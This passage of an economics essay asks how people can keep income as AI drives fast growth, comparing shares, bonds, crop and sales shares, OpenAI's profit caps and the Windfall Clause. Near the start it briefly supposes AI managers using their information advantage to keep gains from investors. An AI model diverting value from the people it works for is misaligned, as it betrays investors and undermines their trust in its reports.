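Even people who keep their shares may own a shrinking part of the economy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats dominated European politics and owned most of Europe's capital, which was mainly land. Within a century or two, they had only a minor role in the richest countries, in many places without a political revolution. Growth had come from factories and railways, and much of it went to newcomers.

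On a pessimistic view, AI would do the same to today's owners. New kinds of capital would appear, and existing investors might not recognise their value or be able to buy them. The fastest-growing firms might need little outside money. Founders and managers, including AI managers, would know more than investors and could keep some of the gains. If newcomers get any of the new value, they can reinvest it, and the original owners' part of the total keeps falling towards zero.

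How quickly this happens depends on how much of the growth owners fail to capture. Suppose people own everything today and the economy grows by 30% a year for 20 years, making it 190 times as large. The table shows the result if they capture only part of the growth on what they own.

| Part of the growth that owners capture | Owners' wealth after 20 years, as a multiple of today's | Owners' part of the economy after 20 years |
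|---|---|---|
| 100% | 190 | 100% |
| 99% | 181 | 95% |
| 90% | 119 | 63% |
| 50% | 16 | 9% |
| 0% | 1 | 0.5% |

A 1% leak eventually shrinks the owners' part to nothing, but at this rate of growth it takes about 300 years to halve it. A 50% leak halves it in under six years. The conclusion for any one lifetime therefore depends mostly on what fraction of new value established owners capture. Supporters of the pessimistic argument guess that it is less than half today, but they have no measurement of it.

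The last row is a fixed claim, whose holder gives up all of the growth by design. Owners who lose half of the growth to newcomers still end up 16 times as rich as someone who accepted a fixed payment of the same initial value. The pessimistic argument is therefore a reason not to trust shares to preserve human control, but it is not a reason to prefer bonds. Its supporters also accept that living standards could rise enormously while people's share of the economy shrinks.

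Railroads fell from 63% of the US stock market's value in 1900 to less than 1%, while newer industries grew. Yet Dimson and colleagues find that railroad shares beat the market as a whole over the same period.

If the newcomers are other people, a leak moves wealth within humanity, much as it moved from zamindars to their tenants. But if they are AI systems with their own property, people as a whole fall behind.

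### Does the share matter if the payment covers a good life?

If a fixed payment covers a good home, food, medical care and some luxuries, it may not matter that other people or machines have a thousand times as much. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on wealth after AI takes over all work, suggests that a very unequal future could feel fairly equal. People might settle among others with similar incomes, even on different planets, and never meet anyone richer. Or the rich might run out of useful things to buy and compete only for prestige goods, such as old works of art.

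The essay nevertheless advises people who expect explosive growth to hold shares instead of bonds, preferably through index funds. In its example, if investments multiplied a thousandfold in a year, someone who saved half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million a year later. A neighbour who spent it all, or who could buy only fixed claims, would still be living on about $50,000.

A payment that covers a good life today may also stop covering one if other people's wealth raises the price of things in fixed supply, such as land. Suppose renting all the land always costs 5% of the economy's output, and people who live on fixed payments need half of it for homes and food. When output is 100, their rent is 2.5 out of a total payment of 20. If output grows 30% a year, rent takes the entire payment after eight years, compared with about 70 years at 3% growth. People who own their homes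 and farmland would be much safer. If AI lets people grow food and build housing on far less land, the problem would be smaller for everyone.

New goods create a milder version of the same problem. An income that paid for a comfortable life in 1900 covered the doctors and travel of the time, but not heart surgery or flights. Someone on a fixed payment could live well by today's standards but not be able to afford a new treatment that adds 30 healthy years, unless competition made it cheap.

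Relative wealth also buys political influence, and holders of fixed claims need governments and courts to keep enforcing their contracts. After 20 years of 30% growth, they would receive about 0.1% of output, and whoever controlled the other 99.9% could outspend them in any dispute over the law. However, they would not lose votes as their share of income fell. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* calls it fairly likely that voters would tax the great fortunes heavily once the economy no longer needed rich people to run it. That would give people back some of the growth, if their votes still counted.

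## Which claims lie between a bond and a share?

People can get part of a firm's growth without checking everything that determines the dividend on an ordinary share. A contract can instead tie their payment to the firm's output or sales, or to its profit within set limits. The table starts with the claims that need the least checking.

| Claim | What the holder receives | What somebody must check | Bad years | Growth kept |
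|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | A fixed sum | Whether the money arrived | Default, and perhaps seizure of assets | None |
| Preferred share | A stated dividend | Whether the money arrived | The dividend stops and holders gain votes or control | None |
| Share of the harvest | Part of the crop | The quantity | The payment falls with the crop | Growth in output |
| Share of sales | Part of the revenue | Quantities and prices | The payment falls but continues even if the firm loses money | Growth in sales |
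| Capped share | Part of the profit, up to a limit | Sales, costs and reinvestment until the holder reaches the cap | Little or nothing | Growth up to the cap |
| Ordinary share | Part of the profit | Sales, costs and reinvestment | Little or nothing | All growth in profit |
| Windfall claim | Part of very high profits only | Profit in every year without a windfall | Nothing | Only extreme growth |

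An indexed bond belongs near the top, because its holder has to check only the index as well as the payment.

### Preferred shares

A company must pay the stated dividend on its preferred shares before it pays ordinary shareholders anything. Missing that dividend is not a default, so the holders usually cannot sue for the money. Their protection depends on what other rights the terms of the shares give them.

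Hart and Moore say that the creditor in their model could equally be a preferred shareholder who gains control of the assets if the firm misses a stated dividend. Such a shareholder has as little to check as a bondholder does, and can recover just as little from a manager who refuses to pay.

Real preferred shares often give weaker rights. Under the New York Stock Exchange's listing rules, holders should be able to elect two directors once a company has missed six quarterly dividends. A manager who owes 20 a quarter could skip five payments, keep 100 for more than a year, and face no new directors. The two directors may also be a minority on the board.

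Many preferred shares are cumulative, which means the company must make up any missed preferred dividends before it pays dividends to ordinary shareholders. This puts pressure on managers who want to pay ordinary dividends, but not on those who would rather keep all the money in the firm.

If the firm truly cannot pay, delaying payment can help both sides. Suppose it owes 80 a year, earns nothing this year and will earn 400 next year. Bondholders might close the firm after the first missed payment. Cumulative preferred shareholders would receive nothing this year and 160 next year, which suits them only if they have something else to live on until then.

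### Pliny's tenants

In a letter of about AD 107, Pliny the Younger, a Roman senator, apologised for missing a friend's first day as consul because he had to find a new way of letting his farms. His tenants owed fixed rents, and their arrears had grown over five years even though he had substantially reduced their debts. Many had lost hope of clearing their debts, so they no longer tried to pay and consumed the produce themselves. The historian Kehoe describes the tenants' indebtedness as chronic.

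A debt too large to repay removes the tenant's reason to produce more. Suppose a tenant owes 160, including arrears, and has 50 left after feeding his family. If he grows another 20, Pliny can take it all and the tenant will still be in debt, so the tenant may as well eat it. If he owed half the crop instead, he would keep 10 of the extra 20, as long as Pliny did not claim that 10 for the old arrears.

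Pliny planned to take a share of the produce and to appoint members of his household to oversee the work and guard his part. He expected this to require great honesty, sharp eyes and many hands. The letter describes only his plan, not whether he carried it out or how it turned out. English lords later moved in the opposite direction by accepting fixed rents. Pliny's tenants had been unable to pay their fixed rents, so he was willing to do more checking in order to collect something.

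Economists have long asked why landlords use crop shares. Alfred Marshall argued in 1890 that they discourage work. If another day in the fields adds 10 to the crop and the tenant would work it for no less than 6, a tenant who keeps half gets only 5 and does not do the work. Steven Cheung answered in 1969 that a landlord can write the amount of work into the contract and enforce it, so a share need not reduce output and can spread the risk of a bad harvest. Joseph Stiglitz's explanation, from 1974, applies when the landlord cannot see the work. A fixed rent gives the tenant the strongest reason to work but leaves him with all the risk, a wage removes both the risk and the incentive, and a share is a compromise between the two. Pliny's letter suggests a simpler reason for shares, since a tenant without savings cannot pay a fixed rent after a bad harvest.

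Konrad Burchardi and colleagues tested how a larger share of the crop affects tenants' work in a field experiment in Uganda, published in 2019. Tenants first agreed to give up half their crop. The researchers then let some of them, chosen at random, keep three quarters. These tenants produced 60% more than those who kept half. Other tenants kept half and received extra cash, which had little effect on output, so the larger share seems to have raised output by improving incentives.

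A landlord might still prefer to take half the output. If the tenant produces 100 when he keeps half and 160 when he keeps three quarters, the landlord gets 50 in the first case and 40 in the second. An owner can therefore rationally choose a share that lowers total output.

### A share of sales

Someone who owns a share of a firm's sales does not need to supervise its work, because customers and their banks have records of what they paid. Costs are easier to invent than sales. In the earlier example, a firm with sales of 400 overpaid a connected company for computing, which cut the payment on a claim to half its profit from 150 to 110. A claim to 37.5% of its sales would have paid 150 however much the firm paid for computing.

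The best evidence comes from taxes. Pakistan made companies pay either 35% of their profit or 0.5% of their total sales, whichever was more. *Production vs Revenue Efficiency With Limited Tax Capacity* (Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2014) uses the country's corporate tax returns from 2006 to 2010 to study how firms responded.

A firm with sales of 1,000 and a profit of 30 owes 10.5 if it reports honestly. It can cut its tax to 5 by inventing enough costs to lower its reported profit to about 14. Inventing more costs saves nothing, because the firm would still owe the turnover tax, which is also 5. If many firms invent costs, an unusually large number should report profits of about 1.43% of sales, where the two taxes are equal.

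Microeconomic Insights' *Designing tax policy in high-evasion economies* shows that the cluster moved to 2.86% when the government doubled the turnover tax rate in 2010. Best and colleagues attribute most of the clustering to false reports, because such a low tax on turnover gives firms little reason to change what they produce. They estimate that taxing turnover instead of profit reduced evasion by up to 60–70% of corporate income. In their model, switching completely to turnover taxes could raise 74% more revenue without reducing firms' total after-tax profits.

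Checking a firm's sales helps someone entitled to a share of its profit much less than someone entitled to a share of its sales. Ecuador's tax authority compared firms' reported revenue with other parties' records and notified almost 8,000 firms in 2011 and 2012, according to a summary from the Cato Institute. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) found that most firms did not respond, and that those that did reported 96 cents of extra costs for each extra dollar of revenue. If such a firm admitted to $100 of hidden sales, its reported profit would rise by only $4. The owner of half its profit would gain $2, while someone entitled to a tenth of its sales would gain $10.

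Firms can hide sales too. In *Corporate Taxation and Evasion Responses*, Lobel, Scot and Zúniga (2024) found that firms in Honduras reported substantially less revenue when a similar minimum tax applied to it. The fall was smaller where the authorities had outside information about a firm's revenue. A share of sales therefore works best when the customers are independent. If the firm in the computing example sold its output to a company in its own group for 200 instead of 400, the 37.5% claim would pay 75 instead of 150.

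A claim on sales can also harm the firm. Suppose a firm owes investors 10% of its sales. It will refuse an order that brings in 100 and costs 95 to fill, because it would lose 5 after paying the investors. In a year with sales of 400 and costs of 390, it would owe them 40 but have a profit of only 10. Pakistan's 0.5% rate was low enough to limit these problems, but investors who want a substantial income from a low-margin firm would need a higher rate.

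Best and colleagues also warn that turnover taxes accumulate as goods pass from firm to firm. Suppose four firms in a chain each add 100 of value, so their sales are 100, 200, 300 and 400. If each owes 5% of its sales, together they owe 50. A single company doing all the work would owe 20. Revenue claims across a whole economy would likewise give AI-run firms a reason to merge, even when separate firms worked better.

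A share of sales pays more when sales grow, but not when the profit margin improves. If AI cut a firm's costs from 90% of sales to 40% and sales stayed the same, profit would rise sixfold but the holder would receive nothing extra.

### OpenAI's capped profits

OpenAI (2019) set up a for-profit company controlled by its nonprofit and limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, so $10 million could return up to $1 billion. Everything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that the cap was by then a single-digit multiple.

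Until the investment reaches its cap, a capped investor has the same reasons to check the firm as any other shareholder. After that, only the nonprofit loses when profit is hidden. Managers and employees with capped shares would even gain if they could take extra profit in a form that did not count towards their caps. The nonprofit was better placed than most outsiders to prevent this because its board controlled the company.

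In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary stock. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, which *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued at about $130 billion. Microsoft received 27%, worth around $135 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation still appoints the company's directors.

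A simplified example shows what the nonprofit gained and gave up. Suppose investors had put in $1 billion, with their returns capped at 100 times that amount, and nobody else had a claim. If the company eventually paid out $50 billion, a nonprofit entitled to the excess would receive nothing, and one with a 26% stake would receive $13 billion. If the company paid out $5 trillion, the first would receive $4.9 trillion and the second $1.3 trillion. The two claims would be worth the same if the company paid out about $135 billion.

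The Foundation recovers some of the extreme gains through a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a set price. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation will receive significant additional stock if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the amount increases with the price. A share price is easier to observe than profit, at least if the shares trade on an open market. The Foundation now also owns the same kind of stock as other investors, so it benefits when they stop managers from diverting profit.

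The caps lasted less than seven years. People who planned to live on profits above a cap would have to make sure the company could not renegotiate the cap without their consent.

### Claims on extreme profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a similar claim for the public. AI companies would sign a binding promise, while extraordinary profits are still unlikely, to donate part of any they make. In the illustrative version, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. It owes 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of gross world product, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%.

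Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of world product, so it would have owed nothing. In a projection for 2060, a company earns $5 trillion when world product is $268 trillion. It would owe about $488 billion, nearly a tenth of its profit.

Signing the clause costs a company little. In a shorter paper on the clause, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) assumed that a company had a 1% chance of reaching that profit by 2060 and would then owe the same sum every year for ever. They estimated the expected cost at about $650 million in present terms. Because the payments are unlikely and may be decades away, the clause cannot support a household that needs an income in the meantime.

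Most of the payment comes from the top slice of profit, so the company can avoid most of the payment by hiding less than half of its profit. If the company in the 2060 example hid 46% of its profit, it would report $2.68 trillion and owe $24 billion, 95% less than it would owe on its full profit. An owner with an ordinary 10% share of the profit would lose only 46% of their payment.

Such a claim also needs more audits than any other in the table. In the earlier example, the firm's output is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 400, and an audit costs 10. If investors receive 50 when output exceeds 300 and nothing otherwise, they receive an average of 12.5 a year. A manager who pays the 50 needs no audit, since nobody would exaggerate output in order to pay more. But if any report of 300 or less escaped an audit, a manager with more than 300 would make that report. Under Townsend's rules,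 investors must therefore audit every report of 300 or less. They do so in 75% of years, and the audits cost an average of 7.5 a year out of their 12.5.

A bond that brings in the same 12.5 on average has a face value of about 12.7. The manager fails to pay it only in the 3% of years when something has gone badly wrong, so audits cost about 0.3. The windfall claim, by contrast, requires an audit in every ordinary year.

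The comparison gets worse when windfalls are rarer. If the claim paid only when output exceeded 396, investors would have to audit in 99 years out of 100, at an average cost of 9.9 a year. Even if they received the firm's entire output in the remaining year, the claim would bring in an average of only about 4 a year.

Random audits reduce the cost. In the first version of the claim, a manager who lies saves 50 but risks losing at least 300 if investors can take everything from a liar. Auditing one low report in six is then enough to deter lying, which cuts the cost from 7.5 a year to 1.25. That is still about four times the cost for the bond.

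Rough information helps too. A company cannot earn profits of 1% of world product if its sales are below that level, so checking sales would rule out almost every company today. Only companies with sales above that level would need a full audit, but they would also have the most money at stake and the best lawyers.

O'Keefe and colleagues discuss how a company could evade the clause, for example by moving profit to a subsidiary or selling its AI systems to a company that had not signed. To prevent this, they would count the profits of the whole corporate group and treat the sale price as profit. They also consider basing the payment on the company's market value, which managers would find hard to push down without upsetting shareholders. But a company can be worth a great deal before it makes any profit, and it would then owe money it might not have. It could pay in new shares instead.

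A company might also break the promise. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, argues that this would often cost less than keeping it. A court might dismiss future windfall profits as speculation, and the people owed the money would need the company's own records to prove otherwise. Suppose the company owes 488 and expects a 30% chance of losing in court and having to pay in full. Breaking the promise would then cost it about 146 on average, plus legal fees. The analysis suggests promising a unique class of shares, because an English court is more likely to order a company to hand over something that money cannot replace.

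### A fixed claim with a small share

A household can also combine fixed claims with shares. Suppose it needs 40 a year to live on and has enough capital to buy a fixed income of 50. The same capital would buy shares that pay 25 at first, partly because buyers pay extra for expected growth and partly because managers divert some of the profit. The household puts four fifths of its capital into fixed claims, which pay 40, and the rest into shares, which pay 5 at first.

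The table shows its income after ten years if dividends grow with the economy, at 3% or 30% a year. In the last two rows, half the firms have defaulted. Their creditors recover 40% of the promised payments, and their shareholders recover nothing.

| After ten years | All in fixed claims | 40 fixed plus the small share | All in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow growth | 50 | 47 | 34 |
| Fast growth | 50 | 109 | 345 |
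| Slow growth, half the firms default | 35 | 31 | 17 |
| Fast growth, half the firms default | 35 | 62 | 172 |

With slow growth and no defaults, the household receives 3 a year less from the combination than from fixed claims alone, but the combination still covers its needs. With fast growth, its income more than doubles. If growth is fast but some firms default, the small share makes up for the defaults because the surviving firms have grown so much.

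The combination fails when growth is slow and many firms default. The household then receives 31 but needs 40. If it had saved all its dividends for ten years, it would have about 57, enough to cover the gap for roughly six years. Putting everything into fixed claims would have given it an income of 35, also too little.

The household can leave most of the checking to others because only a small part of its income today comes from dividends. If managers began to take half of every dividend, that income would fall from 45 to 42.5, while the income of a household with only shares would fall from 25 to 12.5. The household could reduce the checking further by replacing its small share with a share of sales, but it would then miss any gain from rising profit margins.

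Owning both debt and shares also changes which projects people want the firm to choose. In the earlier example, the shareholders of a firm that owed 100 gained on average by passing up a safe project worth 110 for an even chance of 180 or nothing. Someone who owned a tenth of both the debt and the shares would receive 11 from the safe project and an average of 9 from the gamble, so they would vote for the safe project.

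These figures depend on the fixed 40 still covering the household's needs, so it must be indexed if prices rise. They also depend on the firms not all failing together. If one AI system ran every firm and they all defaulted, the combination would pay 16 and fixed claims alone would pay 20. A household could prepare for that only by owning something else, such as its home.
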